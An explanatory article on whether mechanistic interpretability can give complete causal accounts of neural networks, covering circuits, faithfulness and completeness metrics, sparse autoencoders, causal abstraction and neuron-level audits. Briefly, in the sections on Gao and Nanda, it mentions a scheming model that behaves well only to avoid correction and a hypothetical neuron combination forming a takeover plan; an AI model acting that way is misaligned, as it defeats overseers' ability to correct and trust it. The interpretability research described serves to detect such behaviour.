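# Can mechanistic interpretability give complete causal accounts of neural networks, and what instrument would it take?

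## What a complete causal account of a network would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes an input, such as a sentence, as lists of numbers and combines them with many stored constants, called weights, to compute an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not choose how the trained network solves a problem, and they usually do not know how it does so.

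*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces attempts to explain how neural networks work from Geoffrey Hinton's research on distributed representations in 1986, through pictures of what image networks had learned in the 2010s, to a 2020 research programme in which Chris Olah and colleagues described networks as understandable parts joined into circuits. Later studies applied this approach to language models. They have explained parts of what these models do, but each has left something unexplained. Researchers disagree about whether better tools will explain the rest, whether any tool could, and whether it matters. Much of that dispute depends on what "complete" means.

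### The account that already exists

In one sense, a network's weights and the program that uses them are already a complete causal account of it, because together they determine its output for every input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical treatment of the field's methods, grant that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model. But a person who reads through billions of multiplications learns nothing usable from them. An introductory article from Stanford AI Lab lists questions that remain open after the arithmetic is known, including whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy.

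Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare people studying a neural network to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move single atoms at will, but still cannot explain the weather. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. For a neural network, people know essentially everything about the physical process but do not know the algorithm.

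Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as a kind of compression, in the way that an equation and a starting position replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions over time. Being short is not enough, since a zip file of the same table is also short but explains nothing. A complete account here means a description of a network's mechanism that is shorter than the network and explains all of the behaviour in question. Any part of that behaviour the account fails to reproduce or predict is its remainder. The two requirements are in tension, because the easiest way to leave nothing out is to describe the whole network. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude that move, noting that one could trivially widen the scope of an explanation by naming the entire network as the single cause of whatever it does.

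### Networks as causal graphs

A causal graph is a set of nodes that hold values, joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a mechanism, a function that gives its value from the values of the nodes pointing into it. A neural network already fits this description, and Mueller and colleagues say its computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. The researcher chooses how coarse the nodes are, so a node can be one neuron (a single number in the network's internal lists), a whole layer, or something in between.

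Most work on language models concerns the transformer, the design behind current chat assistants. For each word position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. If h is the residual stream before a layer, the layer first produces h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h′ + MLP(h′). Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one and let the rest of the calculation run. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

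An intervention sets a node to a value it would not otherwise have had and lets everything downstream recompute. In the formal notation, do(V = v′) replaces the mechanism of node V with the constant v′. The effect of the node on input x is then the difference between two runs:

m(V = v, given x) − m(do(V = v′), given x)

where v is the node's natural value and m is any score computed from the output. Watching activations without intervening cannot settle whether a node matters, since its value may rise and fall with the output and contribute nothing to it. Geiger and colleagues stress how favourable the conditions are compared with those for a brain or an economy, where nobody can measure and set every variable exactly.

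Two kinds of intervention are common in the literature. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or the value from another input. Activation patching copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another, to measure how much of the difference between the outputs passes through that component. Path patching, a finer version, changes the value only along chosen connections, so that one downstream component receives the new value while the others still receive the old one.

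The choice of replacement value affects the results. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that replacing a component's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset. They used averages over carefully chosen sentences instead, for a reason shown in the small example below.

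### Circuits and how researchers test them

Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small is the field's usual reference case. In this task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers used path patching to find the attention heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. This gave them a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, with 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the position of the repeated name. Others use that signal to reduce attention to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

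To test such a claim, researchers run the circuit alone by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is how closely the result matches the whole network. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit and the network by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores for the right name and the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. If F is that average, M is the whole network and C is the circuit, then the circuit is faithful when |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The network scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit reproduced 87 percent of the network's average logit difference.

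An account can be perfectly faithful while missing half the mechanism. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two internal values, and a = b = 1 on the input under study. If a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only a, and tests it by ablating b (replacing it with zero), the output is still 1.

| Removed from both | Circuit holding only a | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max(1, 0) = 1 | max(1, 1) = 1 |
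| a | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 |

With nothing removed, the circuit and the network give the same output, so the circuit looks complete. When the researcher removes a from both, the circuit's output drops to 0 while the network's stays at 1, which shows that the circuit is missing b. Testing components one at a time in the whole network would have been worse, because removing either a or b alone leaves the output at 1, so neither would appear to matter.

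This comparison checks circuit completeness, the stricter property. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, so the circuit and the network still agree when the same parts are removed from both. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness with an example of the same form as the one above, in which two identical subcircuits run in parallel and feed an OR operation.

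The example also shows why Wang and colleagues chose their averages carefully. Suppose a and b equal 1 on every sentence in the dataset and the researcher ablates with the dataset average. Ablation then replaces 1 with 1 and removes nothing. The circuit without a still outputs 1, as does the network, so the test doesn't reveal b. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the originals but have no repeated name and so no right answer. Such choices can change how a circuit is judged. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, an online write-up of experiments on three published circuits, identifies six ways in which ablation procedures commonly differ and finds the IOI circuit much less faithful under a more precise procedure.

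*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incompleteness largely to parallel routes joined by OR. Finding either route is enough for faithfulness, and because researchers also want small circuits, search procedures favour dropping the other. Checking every combination of components would in principle find the missing route, but the number of combinations doubles with each component, and a circuit of 26 has about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tested a sample instead. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between circuit and network, but a search that picked components one by one to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, nearly the size of the behaviour itself. Self-repair, in which later components make up for the removal of an earlier one, is part of the problem.

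Even a perfect score would cover only the parts of the network that the researchers chose to vary. The IOI study never intervened on the MLPs, so they all ran normally in every test. Removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads account for how attention routes names, but much of the computation the task requires remains unexplained.

Faithfulness and completeness don't guarantee that a circuit is small, so Wang and colleagues added minimality. For each component, there must be some set of other components such that, once they are removed, removing that component too changes the score noticeably. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a circuit can meet this requirement and still contain unnecessary parts. Its example is a network with a working part A and two idle parts that always write −1 and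 +1, which cancel out. Removing just one idle part shifts the output, so each passes the test, but removing both leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The circuit of all three parts is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, and so is the circuit of A alone.

### Features as the parts of an account

Attention heads and neurons are convenient nodes because the network's designers put them there, but they often make poor units of explanation. A single neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads can be polysemantic too, and note evidence that some representations span several layers. An account built from such parts may be correct but explain little, because "neuron 512 was active" has no single meaning.

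Many researchers therefore describe networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. If one direction represents the colour blue, the activations extend further along it when blue is more strongly present. Pushing them further in that direction should make the output more about blue.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for why networks would store properties this way. A list of d numbers can represent only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the hypothesis, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has neurons, which causes slight interference between the features. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which would explain polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues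 caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool for recovering features. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z that is almost all zeros, and a decoder D uses the nonzero entries as weights to add up the corresponding directions. In its standard form, training minimises

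‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The term on the left is the squared reconstruction error, the difference between the true activations and what the SAE rebuilds. The term on the right adds up the sizes of the entries in z and so penalises the use of many features at once. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between them. A larger λ gives a shorter description and a larger error. The tension between shortness and completeness thus appears inside the tool as a number that its user has to choose.

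A related technique replaces parts of the original network with a more readable model, called a replacement model, whose computation researchers can trace. They can then draw a graph of which features influenced which on a given prompt. This graph describes the replacement model, and it explains the original only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

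A circuit identifies where a computation takes place, but not yet what the parts compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Someone who claims that a network follows a certain algorithm needs to test those steps, and causal abstraction provides a way to do so.

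Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple causal model, with a handful of meaningful variables, and a network with millions of activations. It depends on an alignment map, which specifies which activations correspond to each variable and how to compute one from the other. The relation holds if intervening on the network and then translating the results with the map gives the same results as translating first and then making the corresponding interventions on the simple model.

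The Stanford AI Lab article illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and always gives the right total. A researcher suspects that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S1, keeps the third number as w, and outputs S1 + w, and that S1 is stored in L3. If L3 holds twice the sum of the first two numbers, the alignment map divides L3 by 2 to get S1.

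The researcher runs the simple model and the network on two inputs, [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6]. In the simple model, the first input gives S1 = 4, w = 5 and an output of 9, and the second gives S1 = 9, w = 6 and an output of 15. The researcher then reruns the simple model on [1, 3, 5] but sets S1 to 9, its value on the second input, and the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. In the network, L3 is 8 on the first input and 18 on the second, so the researcher reruns the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3 fixed at 18. If the output is 14, it matches the simple model's output under the same swap.

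This operation is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that tests a predicted output. It can separate hypotheses that behavioural testing cannot. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the network adds the last two numbers first and stores that sum in L3. Both algorithms give the same total on every ordinary input, but their predictions differ under the swap. The rival algorithm takes 5 + 6 = 11 from the other run and adds the untouched 1, so it predicts 12.

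A single swap that gives 14 is one piece of evidence. For the simple model to be a causal abstraction of the network, the two must agree on swaps for all inputs, and for w as well as S1. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps on which the two agree. The Stanford AI Lab article notes that a network can be right on every ordinary test and still score below 100% on this measure, because it uses a sound method other than the hypothesized one.

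Researchers also have freedom in choosing the map. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory so that a variable can correspond to a direction spread across many neurons, as features do, rather than to whole neurons. A large network has an enormous number of candidate maps, and more than one may pass, so the same network could have rival accounts.

### Four standards of completeness

Researchers who call an account complete or incomplete may be using any of four standards. The weakest measures how much of one behaviour the account reproduces on a chosen set of inputs. The 87 percent for the IOI circuit is one such figure, and Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. A stricter standard requires all causal paths to that behaviour, including redundant ones that matter only when something else breaks. A third requires the account to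 hold on all inputs, and a fourth requires it to cover all the network's behaviours.

An account can meet one standard without meeting the others. In the max(a, b) example, the circuit with only a reproduced the whole behaviour but missed a path. If a and b were equal on every input the network ever received, that circuit would be faithful on all inputs and still miss the path. If the network instead computes max(a, b, c), and c is 0 on the inputs under study, a circuit of a and b includes every path that is active on those inputs but fails on an input where c is 2.

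People who want to know what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested need an account that holds on all inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", although their definition also accepts success at other practical goals. Some researchers approach this standard by finding a circuit on one variant of a task and scoring it on another, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does with IOI sentences that have a different order of names or a third person. Others search for the worst case, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does by looking for the individual inputs on which the circuit's next-word probabilities differ most from the network's. The IOI circuit did worst on sentences in which the object was romantic, such as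 a kiss or a necklace. The three-step algorithm about repeated names includes nothing about objects, so a reader who knew only the algorithm could not have predicted this.

A complete account of a network would also have to cover all its behaviours. IOI is one sentence pattern, and GPT-2 small continues any text. Mueller and colleagues want an explanation of a behaviour to be selective, covering the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. That is sensible advice for a single circuit, but it means that an account of a whole network would need very many circuits and an explanation of how they share components.

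Among the common measures, loss recovery comes closest to covering many behaviours at once. Loss is a model's average error in predicting text. To measure loss recovery, researchers replace a component's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and calculate how much of the loss increase from ablating the component this avoids. If the original loss is 3, ablation raises it to 8, and the reconstruction gives 3.5, then loss recovery is (8 − 3.5) / (8 − 3), or 90 percent. The score depends heavily on the ablation. If ablation raised the loss only to 4, the same reconstruction would score 50 percent.

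The table sets the usual measures against the standards they test.

| Measure | What it compares | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, or sufficiency | The circuit run alone and the whole network, averaged over chosen inputs | Share of one behaviour |
| Necessity | The network with and without the whole circuit | All causal paths, checked by one removal |
| Circuit completeness | Circuit and network after the same removals | All causal paths among the components varied |
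| Interchange intervention accuracy | Simple model and network after matching swaps | All causal paths that carry the variables named in the hypothesis |
| Behavioural coverage | The number of inputs on which intervening on the components has a sizeable effect, against the total | All inputs, within the chosen dataset |
| Tests on new variants or worst cases | Circuit and network on inputs outside the original set | All inputs, as far as the search extends |
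| Loss recovery | Prediction error with true, rebuilt and ablated activations | Share of behaviour, averaged over many behaviours |
| Unexplained variance | True activations and rebuilt ones | None directly, since it concerns activations |

Necessity amounts to the circuit completeness test with K set to the entire circuit. It would have caught the error in the max(a, b) example, since removing a from the network leaves the output unchanged. Low unexplained variance does not by itself establish that little of the behaviour is missing, because a reconstruction can miss a small part of the activations on which the output depends heavily. The figure can also be high because the reconstruction misses a large part that hardly affects the output. Loss recovery is an average that weights behaviours by how often they occur in the text sample, so a total failure on a rare behaviour barely changes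 the average.

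## The case that a complete account is within reach

Some researchers think networks remain partly unexplained because the field is young. In their view, it has divided networks into the wrong parts, or examined the right parts with poor tools, and better methods will leave less and less unexplained. A researcher who had helped spread the opposite view provided new evidence for this one in late 2026.

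### The aim of understanding whole networks

In 2023, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and his colleagues hoped to break a network into parts simple enough to understand individually, then work out how the whole behaves from how the parts interact. Neurons, the obvious candidates, seemed unsuitable because a single neuron could respond to many unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah's group blamed superposition and set out to overcome it first. Olah did not promise success. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

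Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, restated the ambition in December 2025, after some groups, including Google DeepMind's, had turned to narrower practical goals. Gao argues that behavioural tests often cannot tell rival explanations apart. A scheming model, one that behaves well only to avoid correction, may give the same answers as a model that is not scheming. He compares such tests to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals a few values, whereas a debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

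Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works, and not only that it has worked so far, can judge whether it will carry over to a new system, or at least anticipate a failure.

Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. To test a description of a feature, he favours having a researcher write down when the feature should be active, calculate its activations from that description alone, and replace the real activations with the calculated ones. If the description is good, the network should perform about as well as before. For circuits, he favours causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed account implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the account has missed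 something.

According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. He is encouraged by how much simpler circuits have become. The attention heads in the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels between them. In models that Gao and his colleagues trained to have few connections, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that these are new models rather than existing ones, and his next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, the small predecessor of GPT-2. A score of zero doesn't show how much improvement is possible, and Gao allows that full understanding may be impossible.

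### The cat-and-car neuron

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons by mistake. He thinks a network's own neurons are readable, so researchers can study them directly. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In a 2020 paper, Cammarata, Olah and others described it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which superposition seemed to explain.

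That explanation was discouraging. A network could pack unrelated things together in many almost equally good ways, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the computation from the particular mixture in a neuron. They would have to separate the mixture with a tool such as an SAE, and would then be studying only an approximation of the network.

When Cammarata looked at the images again, he saw that they shared a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to the faces of foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description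 covers cases that "cats and cars" did not, such as the pool table. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

Broader evidence comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers at first found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the layer's neurons become easy to interpret once the network has later architectural improvements, with no change in its size or training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing of features within neurons, the mixing should have persisted. He concludes that architectural problems had overloaded the later layers and that weak tools had made them look even worse.

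This result concerns what caused the mixing in one image network. It does not settle whether neurons are the right parts in general, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an online research note, gives three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. The feature "blue" raises both neurons by 1, and "round" raises neuron 1 by 1 and lowers neuron 2 by 1. The two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), do not interfere, and there are enough neurons for both, but each neuron still responds to both colour and shape. Cammarata's claim therefore needs evidence that individual neurons are readable as well as evidence against superposition.

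### How neurons acquire several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step follows from the one before.

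*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a harder case from the essay. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

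Cammarata now advises researchers not to describe neurons with lists of nouns. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose, such as one that cars and dogs can share, and he believes nobody had noticed them because people were looking for objects. In language models, he finds many neurons that track a feeling or a social cue, such as a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. In a passage that Hyperdimensional reproduces, he says the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out".

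A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, but recursive generalization makes a prediction that researchers can check using the copies of a network that developers often save during training. The neuron should respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself". If the meanings appeared all at once or in no particular order, the account of gradual growth would be wrong.

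Cammarata also argues that each neuron explained makes its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword. Suppose the texts that most activate a neuron are all contracts, so it could detect either legal subject matter or formal English. If its strongest incoming connections are from neurons already linked to courts and lawsuits, and it raises the probability of "plaintiff", the legal reading fits better. He adds that neurons in larger models are more specialised and so easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone who searches directly for "deception" starts from a vague human category, whereas a map of the whole network would show the smaller mechanisms that contribute to deceptive behaviour.

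The crossword argument depends on the early labels being right, because a wrong label can also fit its neighbours, particularly if researchers adjusted the neighbours' labels to match it. Cammarata holds that neurons should at least be part of the toolkit, but says it is highly speculative to think that studying them might be most of what interpretability needs.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata supports these claims with audits, in which he estimates how many units in a language model have an understandable job. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he counted neuron poles instead of neurons, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity as separate units.

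The distinction comes from how neurons work in many current language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe a design called SwiGLU, in which the activation of a neuron is

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the layer's input, and g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g·h acts as a gate. When the gate is open, a has the same sign as u·h, which can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of output weights. A positive activation pushes the residual stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

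In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. HeadTopics notes that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

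He also returned to GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of them. Using current AI tools, he estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Audit | Model | Unit counted | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
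| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | Neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The top and bottom rows of the table concern different models and count different things, so they do not show a rise from 1.7 to 90 percent. thezvi warns against reading them that way. A neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated meaning on its negative side counts as two successes in a tally of poles, but it could fail a test that required one meaning for the whole neuron. Even if both poles only had to be understandable, a smaller share of neurons than of poles would pass. If 90 percent of poles passed and the failures fell at random, only 81 percent of neurons would have two passing poles.

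The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare because they describe the same network. The 70 percent figure comes from a sample of 500 neurons, so its margin of error is only about 4 points either way. But the criterion changed between the two audits. The 2023 project had an AI model write an explanation of each neuron, then scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. An explanation can correctly name a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activations badly, because it omits the neuron's secondary meanings or doesn't indicate how strongly the neuron will respond. The rise could come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both. To find out, researchers would need to score the new descriptions by the 2023 method.

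### Whether the descriptions are right

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata thinks a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network represents them as similar. Part of the disagreement is therefore over what to count, so Nanda could accept every description in the audit and still reject the 90 percent figure.

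Work from outside Goodfire gives Cammarata some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce the word "John" in answer to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common, but it has the same effect on the output, through its negative pole. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention John.

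This finding is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A tally of main jobs would record only Colorado, but a researcher would also need to know about the rare mode to predict the model's behaviour on a text about tornadoes.

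Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *Causal Abstraction*, raised the problem of evaluation. People are good at finding themes, and an AI tool that must describe every neuron will produce a description whether or not a real theme exists. Cammarata arrived at the V-shape reading after seeing the images, so its fit to those images is weak evidence for it. The responses to pool tables and snail shells are better evidence to the extent that the V-shape reading predicted them in advance.

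Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues put descriptions through several tests of this kind. In detection, someone who has only the description must pick out the texts that activate the neuron. In simulation, they must predict how strongly the neuron will respond, and in input synthesis, they must write new text that should activate it. The researchers also use random directions as a baseline. These are random mixtures of neurons that should have no function of their own, so if the same procedure described them just as well, its success with neurons would mean little. The researchers conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". Their simulation test resembles the one Gao proposes, but his is stricter because the simulated values must also keep the network working when they replace the real ones.

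Another way to test descriptions is to use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and other readouts and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. If the descriptions were mostly noise, they would not have led to such neurons. But a detector can be useful and still miss many cases, so these results do not establish that the descriptions are complete.

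### From labelled neurons to an explained behaviour

Even a correct label on every neuron might leave a behaviour unexplained. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, objects that a full explanation must also cover how the neurons connect. HeadTopics attributes the same point to Nanda.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network screens messages and has three neurons. A is 1 if the message mentions a password, B is 1 if it mentions an administrator, and C is 1 if it mentions both. Otherwise each is 0, and these descriptions are exactly right. The network's score is a weighted sum of the three values, and it raises an alert if the score is above 0. Now suppose a second network has the same neurons but different output weights.

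| Message mentions | A | B | C | Network 1: A + B | Network 2: A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A password only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, alert | 1, alert |
| An administrator only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, alert | 1, alert |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, alert | 0, no alert |

The same labels are correct for both networks, but the second one sends no alert when a message mentions both a password and an administrator, which may be the case its users care about most. A reader needs the weight −2, as well as the label "mentions both a password and an administrator", to know that C cancels the alert.

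Cammarata's emphasis on what a neuron does to the computation partly answers this objection. If the description of C includes "lowers the alert score by 2", the behaviour follows by arithmetic. Real networks are harder because many neurons contribute to each output, often through later layers, and researchers must find the ones that matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that this search is manageable in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve more parts than tracing it through an SAE. They find the neurons in a circuit using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. A sparse circuit of neurons also has the advantage of describing the original network rather than a substitute.

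Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would alert anyone. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more. Cammarata would reply that the rest of the network narrows the possibilities, because a dangerous combination has to act through later neurons, which would have their own labels. That could help researchers find such a plan, but to guarantee that none exists, they would have to rule out every harmful combination, including those that pass through neurons they do not understand.

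Even a small share of such neurons could affect many explanations. If 3 percent of poles remain unexplained and a behaviour depends on 100 poles drawn at random, researchers have about a 5 percent chance of understanding all of them. The poles in real circuits are not drawn at random, and a pole that nobody understands may contribute little. Still, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read how the model recalled it, even though no single neuron held the answer.

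## The case that a complete account is impossible or unnecessary

Cammarata and Gao expect better methods to keep shrinking the unexplained part of a network. Their critics hold two views, neither of which depends on the other. Some think that no account of a large network can be both complete and short, whatever tools researchers build. Others leave that question open but think researchers should aim at something else, because partial understanding is enough for the work that matters.

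### The argument from compression

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that a complete account is impossible. All of an advanced model's abilities are in its weights, which fill terabytes. Researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If it existed, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far simpler in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018 about networks that recognise pedestrians. If simple rules could do it, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

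Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that people can compress a model a good deal by picking out its main features. But they expect this compression to lose the many unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and the risks often lie in them.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) offers a mathematical version of the argument, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs as f. Suppose an explanation g is simpler, so that K(g) < K(f). If g gave the same output as f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for f. This is impossible, so g must be wrong on at least one input.

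This limit is weaker than it looks. It concerns the shortest possible program, which can be far shorter than the network's weights. A terabyte network that only adds three numbers has a tiny K(f), and one line describes its outputs perfectly. An account of its mechanism would need more than one line, but could still be much shorter than a terabyte. The theorem also establishes only "some non-zero error", which could mean being wrong on one input in a trillion or on half of them.

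Some behaviours can be compressed into simple rules. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Go is much more complex, and so are the networks that play it well. A system that does many things at a human level should be even harder to compress, since people can both play Go and recognise objects. The paper also notes that engineers have compressed image-recognition networks considerably, but people still can't read the smaller networks.

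A complete account of a whole language model could be much shorter than the model's weights and still far too long to remember. Suppose a model has a million behaviours and each takes one page of 3 kilobytes to explain. The full account would be 3 gigabytes, over 300 times smaller than a terabyte model. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about 33,000 hours, or some 16 working years. But people could look up the page they needed, as programmers do with large software systems. The numbers are invented and ignore the ways behaviours interact, but the example shows that the argument depends heavily on requiring the account to fit in a paragraph.

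The point about unusual cases is harder to answer because it also applies to single behaviours, as the IOI circuit's trouble with kisses and necklaces showed. If a behaviour consists mostly of such exceptions, a complete account of it could be very long.

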